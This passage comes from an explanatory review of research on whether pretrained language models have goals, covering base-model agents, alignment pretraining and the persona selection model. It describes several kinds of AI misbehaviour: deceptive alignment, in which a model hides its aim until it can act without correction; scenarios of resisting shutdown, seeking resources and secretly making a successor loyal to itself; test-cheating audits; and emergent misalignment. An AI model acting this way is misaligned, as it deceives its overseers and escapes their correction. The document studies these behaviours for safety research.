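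This behaviour is goal-directed by the blocked-route test, because if the reward moves, the transformer finds it again. But its goal came from the algorithm it learned to predict. Training it with the same loss on recordings of an algorithm that learned to avoid reward would have taught it to avoid reward. The researchers also filled the training data with complete records of learning, which are much rarer in ordinary text.

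*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) suggests that predictors can also learn longer units of behaviour. It applies reinforcement learning to controllers inside a pretrained model rather than to the model's choice of each token. Models trained this way learned from rare rewards in cases where the usual method failed. The useful units of behaviour seem to have come from prediction, while the reward determined what the model used them for.

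### Playing better than the players

A predictor can even pursue a goal better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the text of online chess games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500 when they played at a very low temperature. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and near zero the model almost always takes the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

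Suppose that in some position each weak player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. An accurate predictor gives the moves these same probabilities. If it samples its move from them, it also finds the best move only 40% of the time, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best one every time. This has the same effect as letting the players vote, because the best move gets more votes than any single blunder. Across four such positions, the model's chance of finding the best move in all of them would rise from 2.6% to 100%.

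Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the data for any position, a predictor that picks moves using its unaltered probabilities can't beat the best player in its data. Lowering the temperature helps only if players make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it every time. This may be why the third model did no better than 1,500. The researchers found less variety among the moves in its training games, and suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes.

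Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

These models were not rewarded for winning, so a model can become more skilled at reaching a goal than the players in its training data without being trained on the goal itself. Zhang and colleagues say that their method removes errors. If the players had all been trying to lose, the same method would have produced a model that was unusually good at losing. Zhang and colleagues do not claim evidence of new reasoning, and they did not show that the models search through possible moves.

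### Signals that resemble reward learning

The evidence from inside a large language model is more direct. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things are going than expected:

error = reward now + value expected from here − value expected before

Suppose a player expects 4 points from going left. It goes left, scores nothing, and reaches a position from which it expects 9 points. The error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. If the player corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, it will then expect 4.5 points from going left. (The full formula also discounts later rewards slightly.)

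Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B, a model released by Meta. They had it play a text game in which it chose left or right, reached an apple or an orange, and chose again to receive points. Over 30 rounds it often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance. A simulated learner that used temporal-difference errors matched the large model's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeated its past choices.

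The researchers then broke the model's activity into features and found one that rose and fell with the simulated learner's errors (a correlation of 0.58). When they switched this feature off, the model played significantly worse. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a learner on a 5 by 5 grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt included the true rewards rather than random ones, and worse when the researchers switched off four error-like features. Switching off unrelated features had little effect.

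The last experiment had no rewards. The model read a random walk through a network of 15 words, each linked to four others, and predicted the next word. It again had features that resembled temporal-difference errors, this time about which words were likely to come up over the longer run. Switching off one of these features reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the best possible was 25%. A model can therefore use a signal like this to predict, and finding one doesn't show that the model prefers any outcome.

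In the game, the preference came from the prompt, in which Demircan and colleagues told Llama that it was an optimal reinforcement learning agent and should get as many points as possible. They attribute the signals to next-token training but don't specify whether they used the base version of Llama 3 or the one that Meta had trained further for chat. They also examined only one model in detail and did not work out how it computes the errors.

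### Could a predictor have an aim of its own?

In an interview on AXRP, Evan Hubinger argues that we should expect training to produce models that search, because search is a fairly simple procedure that works in many situations. Learning one planning procedure and supplying it with each person's goal would be more compact than learning separately how a general, a burglar and a chess player respond to every obstacle. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues likewise doubt that a loose collection of rules of thumb could predict people well enough for human-level performance. They suggest that once a model contains a planner, it might be easy for gradient descent to repurpose that planner to serve an aim of the model's own.

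An instrumental predictor would also need to understand its training. Suppose a model had the goal of increasing the number of paperclips in the world. If it wrote about paperclips at every opportunity, its loss would rise and gradient descent would change it. A model that understood this would predict "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is" and wait until it could act without being corrected. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. On the training text, the model's predictions would match those of a model without such a goal, so both would have the same loss.

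The main argument against this is that a predictor doesn't need such an aim. Any good predictor needs a detailed model of the world, and once it has one, the instruction to predict the text adds very little complexity. An aim such as making paperclips has to be specified as well, and it doesn't lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think deception is considerably less likely in a model trained to predict than in one trained to satisfy human preferences, which are hard to specify even for a system that knows a lot about the world.

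They see a complication, though. A predictor must also represent how facts about the world become training text, for example that the text is whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. They call this the model's camera. An instrumental predictor could work out what the camera will show whenever it needed to, without a fixed, built-in rule. But it would need a different sort of camera to measure its own success, such as a way of counting paperclips.

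The comparison depends on which camera takes less information to specify. Suppose that each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a given design. If the text camera takes 30 bits and the paperclip counter takes 40, an honest predictor is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as one that pursues paperclips. Swapping the two figures would reverse the odds. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real network, and gradient descent may not favour short descriptions in this way. The comparison also assumes, without a test, that getting from an aim to a good prediction takes almost no work.

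The order in which a model learns things could matter too. Early in training, it might aim at something that only roughly matches prediction, such as producing grammatical sentences. If it came to understand its training before gradient descent had corrected this aim, it could start predicting well to keep training from changing it. Hubinger and colleagues expect further training to remove such aims. They also expect a predictor to learn about its own situation fairly late, because that knowledge helps it predict only a little of the text, such as papers about language models or writing by other AIs.

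Training on fixed data never rewards a model for acting on an aim about the world. An instrumental predictor must also care about the distant future, which pretraining doesn't directly reward. But if an aim never affects the predictions, the loss doesn't penalise it either. The aim would probably still be some disadvantage, since a network that uses part of its limited computation to work out why it should predict well has less left for predicting.

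For pretraining alone, the arguments against a model acquiring lasting goals of its own seem stronger, because the planning that helps it predict people can serve each character's goals without serving any permanent goal of the model's. But both sides assume that we can describe a network as a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and real networks may not divide up so neatly. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

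### Agents inside a predictor's hypotheses

To solve a hard prediction problem, even an honest predictor might search for a useful algorithm and run one that has an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the predictor would have no reason to avoid this, because its own objective covers nothing that the algorithm might damage. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued for an extreme version of this worry, in which agents inside a perfect predictor's hypotheses could take control of its predictions.

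The perfect predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. In the form given by *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the starting probability of a string of bits x is

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p in bits), over all programs p whose output begins with x

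Suppose only two programs fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the shorter one has 80% of the total weight in predicting the next bit. If it predicts that bit wrongly, its weight falls to zero.

Mark Xu sets out Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some very short programs simulate whole universes. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can produce very complex patterns. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a procedure for reading some of the cells could fit into about 16 bytes. The Solomonoff prior weights programs only by their length, so the program can run for as long as life takes to evolve.

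The inhabitants might realise that someone in another universe was using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. If they wanted to influence those decisions, they could simulate that universe, work out what data its predictor would receive, and write the same data into the cells that a simple program would read. Their universe would then be one of the predictor's successful hypotheses, and they could alter its prediction at a crucial moment by changing the cells.

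The competing hypothesis is a program that simulates our own universe and picks out the sensor that the data came from. Specifying one sensor in a universe may take a great many bits. The inhabitants of the other universe have an advantage because they care only about places where someone is using the predictor to make important decisions, which narrows down where to look. If the two programs differ in length by 10 bits, the shorter one gets about 1,000 times the weight of the longer one.

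One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then betrays us must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu replies that the betrayal needn't be written into the program, because it follows from what the inhabitants decide to do. Another objection is that the inhabitants may be unable to control the cells that the simplest programs would read. Xu answers that they could send their message through many cells at once, and that the program that always predicts correctly also has to read its data from an awkward place.

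Cole Wyeth was sceptical of the argument but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), and now thinks it exploits a real flaw. Solomonoff induction includes no assumption that its data reach a computer somewhere in the world, so it gives no special weight to readings from a robot's camera over readings from the inside of a star. A hypothesis about beings who seek out decision-makers makes the camera readings less surprising. But the argument also requires another universe that is simple, evolves intelligent life fairly quickly and has enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing universes they can never visit. The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an intervention it predicts fails to happen. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

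The main reply is that no real system can run Solomonoff induction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses that it is uncomputable, although computable approximations exist, and some researchers regard language models as one. But a system can favour simple explanations, as Solomonoff induction does, without being able to run the strangest hypotheses that Solomonoff induction includes. Llama 3 70B puts each token through 80 layers of computation, far too few to simulate the history of a universe and find out what its inhabitants would want us to believe.

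A more capable predictor might not need to run the simulation. It could reason that its data may come from a simulation, and that whoever runs that simulation may be about to interfere. Hubinger and colleagues take this possibility seriously for a predictor that considers every conceivable source of its data. They would prefer a predictor that considers only physical sources, such as a particular set of websites, but they think the only way to tell which kind a network has become is to examine its internals.

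## Goal-directed behaviour in models that have only been pretrained

Researchers can also look for goals directly, by giving a base model a task or a choice and seeing what it does. Base models can pursue goals that their prompts suggest, sometimes by running real software over many steps. The experiments don't show that a base model keeps a goal from one prompt to the next, though few researchers have looked for one that does.

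### A model with no default speaker

If you ask a chatbot what it wants, the answer comes from the assistant character that its developers trained it to play. A base model has no default character, so when a document begins "My job is to", it has to infer who is writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this opening and others, such as "I would describe myself as", to see which characters base models take on, and sorted the completions into categories such as mental health and coaching. We can't say what a base model wants without giving it an opening, and the opening partly determines the answer.

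A base model doesn't write only one side of a conversation either. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested base models on tasks in which a model calls a tool, such as a weather service, and waits for the result. If nothing stops it, a base model writes the call and eventually invents the tool's reply as well, since a record of such an exchange contains both. The researchers therefore used a program that stopped the model whenever it began writing the tool's or the user's part. This means they tested the model together with this program, which determined which of the model's words counted as actions.

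A base model's performance can depend heavily on the wording and layout of the prompt. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested base models on the same 100 software bugs in several formats. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B fixed 4% of the bugs per attempt when the record of the work was entirely in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when the record mixed ordinary notes with tagged commands. The mixed format also began with three steps copied from another model's work, and without them the model fixed 24%. The model's weights were the same throughout. A base model may therefore fail a test only because the prompt didn't suggest a character who would pursue the goal, and when it succeeds, the prompt may be partly responsible.

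A base model that describes a character who wants power has only produced text about a goal. If the model also acts to get power, the goal may still belong only to the character. If the goal were the model's own, it should appear across many different prompts.

### Base models with tools

The strongest evidence that base models act towards an outcome comes from Qin and colleagues' main experiment, which tested six base models on 500 real software bugs. Each model continued a log in which someone writes a short thought and then a command. A program ran the command, added the computer's output to the log and let the model continue, for up to 30 steps. The first three steps came from a post-trained model's work on the same bug. The researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution, though the steps could point to relevant files.

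In one of the two set-ups, the models fixed between 7% and 38% of the bugs per attempt. Their behaviour after a failed test helps distinguish steering towards a goal from writing plausible commands. After a failure, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B made another valid change 32% of the time, and the base version of MiMo-V2.5 did so 28% of the time. Their post-trained versions did so about twice as often (64% and 57%), though in a different set-up. These base models therefore sometimes try another change when a test fails, but usually they don't.

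The program also gave the models some help. If a model kept repeating an action, the program prompted it once to try something else. If a model tried to submit its work without having changed any files, as some base models tended to do, the program rejected the first attempt. This tendency makes sense in a predictor, because a log that ends too early is still plausible.

The goal in these runs belongs to a character in the log. The log begins with a description of a bug and somebody starting to work on it, so the most likely continuation is more work on the bug. The commands change real files, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would try to fix the bug if the log had begun with somebody doing something else.

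Qin and colleagues also checked whether the models tried to cheat by looking up the answer. The bugs came from public projects, so a model with internet access could have searched for the published fix. In 24,000 runs, the base models tried to use the network 144 times, and they seemed to be looking for the fix in only 17 of those attempts (0.07% of runs). We might expect more such searches if the models had been trying to pass the test by any available means. But the audit covered only this shortcut, and a model continuing a programmer's log would rarely take it, because programmers fixing a new bug have no published answer to look up.

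### Pretraining on records of agents

Models described as "only pretrained" may now be trained on more than text that people wrote for each other. Qin and colleagues tested their own 30-billion-weight model at nine points during its pretraining. The first stage used general text, and the second added questions with answers and examples of following instructions. At the end of the second stage, 10% of the model's attempts to fix software bugs succeeded. In the third stage, they added records resembling those of AI agents at work and let the model read longer passages, and the success rate rose to 27%. The model also tested its changes more often and got stuck in repetitive loops less often.

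The developers made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much the agent records contributed. They could have contributed a lot, since Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned to seek rewards by predicting records of an agent seeking them. But the developers' model was still trained only to predict, and it could pursue a goal to some extent before it saw any of these records. The 10% is the better estimate of what more ordinary text provides, though it comes from a single model, which had to handle logs longer than any passage it had been trained on.

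### Succeeding once in 128 attempts

Oh and colleagues compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of tool-use tasks. In one set, the model had to search a simulated online shop and buy a product that matched a description exactly. The researchers gave each model 128 attempts at every task.

| Gemma-4-31B in the online shop | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
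| Succeeded on every attempt | 0% of tasks | 26% of tasks |
| Succeeded on some attempts | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44% |

The base model managed to buy the right product at least once in far more of the tasks, but it did not complete a single task reliably. Succeeding once in 128 attempts is a low bar. If a model has only a 1.5% chance of success on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 86% of the time:

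1 − (1 − 0.015)¹²⁸ = 0.86

The result shows that the base model can produce successful sequences of actions for most of the tasks, but not that it was steering towards a purchase on a typical attempt. For the largest model in each of the four families studied, the base version's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell to almost nothing as the number of attempts grew. Each attempt may be more like that of a different shopper, some of whom are careful while others lose track of what they came for. Clumsiness would also make a model inconsistent, so the table can't rule out that the base model pursued the same goal every time and did it badly, but it gives us no reason to think so.

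### Choices between outcomes

Researchers can also ask a model to choose between outcomes and check whether its choices are consistent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 100 ladders, each an ordered series of seven outcomes. A ladder might consist of increasingly large donations to a hospital. Someone who wanted the hospital to have more money should prefer each step to the one before.

The study included one base model, GLM-4.5, as a baseline. Its answers followed the expected trend closely, with a fit of 0.964 out of 1, above the average of 0.932 for all the models tested. But they were in strictly the right order only 10.1% of the time, the lowest score of any model, compared with an average of 59.5%.

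The strict score exaggerates the difference, because one mistake anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent, a model that got each one right 68% of the time would order the whole ladder correctly about 10% of the time, and one that got each right 92% of the time would do so about 60% of the time. So the base model seems to distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, but unreliably. A model could learn to do that from text about what people approve of. The answers were text about goals and had no effects, so they don't show the model pursuing a goal. A single base model is also too few to generalise from.

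We would also expect a base model's choices to resemble those of the people who wrote its training text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with human participants in a large collection of psychology experiments and found that base models behaved more like the participants than post-trained models did. Newer base models were more human-like than older ones, while the gap between base and post-trained models grew. One possible explanation in the paper is that base models reproduce human reasoning biases, which post-training then replaces with correct answers. These findings fit the simulator view. A model with a strong aim of its own should choose differently from people when that aim is at stake, but the experiments were not designed to test for this.

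### Changing what the training text says about AI

These studies tested finished base models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead changed the pretraining text and measured the effect on the models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. Some of the models were also trained on millions of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. For another model, the researchers removed most of the text about AI by discarding about 9% of the documents.

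The models then answered 4,174 questions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Each question's bad option offered something useful for many different goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Every prompt for the base models began with a statement that the model was an artificial intelligence. Finally, all the models went through the same post-training, first fine-tuning on conversations and then training on pairs of better and worse answers.

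The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad option. It covers the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the invented documents were based on. After post-training, the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
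| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour added only at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so the first base model's 44.7% is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches a model to misbehave. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so this tendency pulls the score towards 50%, and it may explain some of the gap between this model's score and that of the model trained on little text about AI. The results far from 50% are more convincing. Half a billion tokens about badly behaved AIs, mixed into the last billion tokens of training, raised the base model's score to 73.5%, and the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered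 it to almost zero.

The documents also affected answers to questions they had not been written for. On another 1,503 questions, taken from textbooks, documents showing good behaviour lowered the score from 40% to 6% when added throughout training. Documents showing bad behaviour had no effect when added throughout training, but raised the score to 68% when added at the end.

This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the text about AI and kept the models' design and post-training the same. Training on these documents rewarded a model for predicting what the AI in them did, not for choosing the good or bad option itself. When a prompt later told the model that it was an AI, the model predicted similar behaviour from itself, and some of the difference between models survived post-training. However, the researchers did only one training run for each kind of text, so chance differences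 between runs may explain some of the smaller gaps.

After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs throughout its training chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text (26.8% against 41.0%), which the idea of a self-fulfilling prediction would not lead us to expect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, but say they lack a clear explanation. What a model reads can therefore affect its later behaviour without the model simply copying what it read.

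### Expectations about a character

Tice and colleagues measured how a model predicts an AI would choose, which doesn't show whether the model itself pursues goals. The models picked one of two letters and took no action. Every base-model prompt named an AI as the speaker, so the results concern only that character. The researchers describe the test as a measure of tendencies and say that models this small lack the skills for more realistic tests.

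Two of their less successful experiments suggest that the models had learned fairly specific expectations. The documents about good behaviour made little difference to the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits. When the researchers used fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the models improved much less on the high-stakes questions. The fiction may have helped less because most of it was about plot and scenery. But if the documents had given the models a generally good character, we would expect the personality scores to change more and the stories to have a larger effect.

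An expectation about a character can still matter a lot once developers choose that character for their product. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes how an assistant that post-training assembles from fragments of many speakers could inherit values that nobody intended. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some support from an artificial world in which the researchers controlled all the training data. They varied the share of "misaligned" examples in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to misbehave in a narrow area. A larger share made the misbehaviour spread further on one harder task but made no difference on an easier one. Repeating this with large language models would mean pretraining many of them from scratch, which the paper describes as too expensive.

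Base models also seem to learn to represent assistant-like characters during pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a direction in post-trained models' internal activity that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models they came from, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. This doesn't mean that the base models preferred to be such characters.

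### Ability, candidate goals and a lasting aim

Good evidence supports the claim that pretraining gives models the ability to pursue goals. Base models can use tools, notice failures and sometimes recover from them, and in Qin and colleagues' model this began before the developers added records of agents. The ability is unreliable and depends on a prompt that sets up the task, but post-training doesn't have to create it from nothing.

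The evidence that pretraining also gives a model a set of possible goals is more indirect. Tice and colleagues show that pretraining can give a model expectations about what an AI will try to keep or gain, and that these expectations can influence the finished assistant. Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a larger model with tools would act on such expectations over a long task.

The claim that base models have no single goal across prompts rests mostly on the lack of any sign of one. Their behaviour changes readily with the prompt, and the base version of Claude gave roughly even odds to the two outcomes of a coin flip that decided whether the assistant would get a task it liked or one it disliked. But tests of bug fixing and shopping could easily miss a goal that mattered only in rare situations. Gilg and colleagues looked directly for preferences shared by a model's characters, but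 they used post-trained models.

Tice and colleagues have released their models and questions, so other researchers could give the base models similar choices in prompts that open by naming a nurse or a medieval king. If training on text about power-seeking AIs made only the AI characters seek power, the model would have learned something about AIs. If the nurse and the king also sought power more, the change would be harder to attribute to any one character.

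## Fine-tuning: choosing a character or creating an agent

A base model can write a helpful assistant's lines if its prompt contains enough sample conversations. Post-training makes it write that way without the samples. It might do this by selecting one of the many characters the model can already write, in which case the assistant's goals were available after pretraining. Or it might build an agent that the base model didn't contain. The mathematics and most of the experiments support the first account, but some results show that post-training also adds something new.

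### Training examples as evidence

When a base model reads a suspicious line in a manager's emails, it gives more probability to the manager being a schemer. Marks and colleagues describe a view on which fine-tuning works in a similar way. A base model that reads a question has, in effect, many hypotheses about who will answer it. Training it to give a certain answer strengthens the hypotheses that predicted that answer and weakens the others. The fine-tuned model still predicts text, but with different expectations about the speaker. Revising probabilities given evidence is called conditioning in probability theory, so the view's slogan is "fine-tuning = conditioning".

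This comparison is only rough for training on example answers, because gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives an exact result for a common kind of reinforcement learning.

They start with what happens if training maximises reward and nothing else. If one answer scores slightly higher than all the others, the best strategy is to give that answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

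objective = average reward − β × KL[new ‖ base]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which active inference also uses, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Written out for every possible text x, the objective is

sum of new(x) × [r(x) − β ln(new(x) / base(x))]

where r(x) is the reward for x. Now define a target distribution:

target(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the target into the objective gives

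objective = β ln Z − β × KL[new ‖ target]

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the new model matches the target, so the target is the best possible model. In other words, the new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.)

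This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds an answer inoffensive. If two answers start out equally likely, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3, fine-tuning changes their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. We would get the same numbers if we learned that the reader wasn't offended and used Bayes' rule to infer which answer the model had given.

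### How far reward can raise a character

The same formula applies to characters if all of a character's answers get the same reward. Suppose one character writes 10% of a base model's answers and gets a reward of 1 for each, while all the others get 0. With β at 0.25, its weight becomes 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46, against 0.9 for the rest, so its share rises to 0.86. A share of 1 would bring more reward, but the larger penalty would lower the objective from 0.46 to 0.42.

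| Share in the base model | Share when β = 1 | Share when β = 0.25 | Share when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.86 | over 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A character with a share of 0 stays at 0, however much reward it would get. If real training had this limit, post-training could only choose among characters learned in pretraining.

A real network need not obey it, for several reasons. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so nothing has a share of exactly 0, and a small enough β can make something very rare common. The formula also describes the best of all possible distributions, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to produce that distribution with any setting of its weights. Gradient descent changes weights that affect many texts at once, so rewarding one answer can alter others in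 ways the formula doesn't predict. Training may also not get near the target. Hubinger and colleagues note that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance.

Fine-tuning can also produce a character that the base model would practically never show, even when training follows the formula exactly. This is because the formula reweights individual texts, and a character is a pattern across many texts. Suppose a base model flatters the user in 10% of conversations, at random. The chance that it flatters in all of 100 separate conversations is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If flattery earns an extra reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the trained model flatters in more than 99.9% of conversations, and the chance that it flatters in all 100 is 96%.

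Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, since a model avoids collapse by staying close to a target distribution. They may be right about the mathematics, but the fine-tuned model is still just as goal-directed. The target works like the preference prior in active inference, and the reward determines which outputs it favours. For example, a chess predictor conditioned on winning will choose moves that win.

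### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out the persona selection model, which applies the idea of conditioning to AI assistants. It builds on the simulator view. It holds that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

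A character in this sense can behave differently in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends. The person's values must stay the same, and so must the way the person responds to each kind of situation.

Marks and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. They expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. This explains some odd results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond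 as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

The theory may also explain where some apparent goals come from. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so a model would have learned from its training text that it is a plausible secret goal for an AI character. Because the opening already implied a secret goal, the continuation is evidence about which goals a model can draw from its training text, but not evidence that Claude wants to make paperclips.

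### Insecure code and broad hostility

The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on requests for help with code, paired with answers containing security flaws that nobody had asked for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data consisted of 6,000 such exchanges. The resulting models wrote insecure code and also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

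On the persona selection model, the flawed code is evidence about who is writing it. One objection is that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so the language model should have become careless. But insecure code could be evidence of both carelessness and malice, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the language model initially assigns probabilities of 1% to a programmer being malicious, 20% to careless and 79% to competent, and that these programmers write insecure code in 90%, 30% and 1% of cases, respectively.

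| Insecure answers in a row | Malicious | Careless | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| 1 | 12% | 78% | 10% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost 0% |

Carelessness is the better explanation for one bad answer but not for ten, because a careless programmer would have got some of them right. But if careless programmers made these particular mistakes 95% of the time, carelessness would still be the better explanation after ten, and the theory would have predicted no hostility in the model. Nobody measured these frequencies beforehand, so the theory offers more of an after-the-fact explanation of emergent misalignment than a prediction of it.

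The control experiments are more persuasive. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found no such effect when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational. Writing flawed code for a class isn't malicious, so the same code is no longer evidence of bad character. Developers now apply this in a technique called inoculation prompting, changing the training prompts to ask openly for the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. If bad outputs simply damaged a model's good behaviour, it would be hard to explain why changing the request matters so much.

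### Features that carry a character

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on some of the model's pretraining data to break its activity into 2.1 million features, and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave.

The most powerful feature was one that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Several other strong features represent sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that making a villainous or sarcastic character more active lowers the training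 loss, because it makes bad advice more probable, but also brings out the character's other habits.

Two further findings suggest that the character was already there. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so it could hardly have specified a whole personality. The second finding is that fine-tuning a misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. It seems unlikely that so little training could have removed a newly created agent, but it could have switched the model back to another character.

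*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, between 17% and 35% of the models' responses to test questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers. Strengthening one feature in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B raised its share of misaligned responses to 62%. Most of the features that had this effect produced talk of gaining power and control.

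To find where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. The features responded to stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the format of the answers or the machine-written phrasing matters. The persona selection model offers another explanation, that a model learns about villains from a story about a villain but learns about the Assistant from an answer in a conversation. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment, the documents were about AIs, and they did affect the finished assistant.

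The numbers also fit conditioning only loosely. An ideal reasoner that had seen thousands of bad answers and no good ones would be almost certain that the Assistant was bad, yet these models still gave mostly acceptable answers. They may have learned a mixture of characters, or a character who behaves badly mainly on tasks like those in the training data.

### An assistant before post-training

If post-training selects an existing character, something like the Assistant should be present in base models. *The Assistant Axis* tested this by having three post-trained models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recording their average internal activity in each. Subtracting the average across all roles from the default assistant's activity gave a direction that measures how much a model is acting like the assistant. Pushing a model's activity in the opposite direction made it stop identifying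 as an AI. Qwen 3 32B, for example, wrote that it was born in São Paulo when playing an economist.

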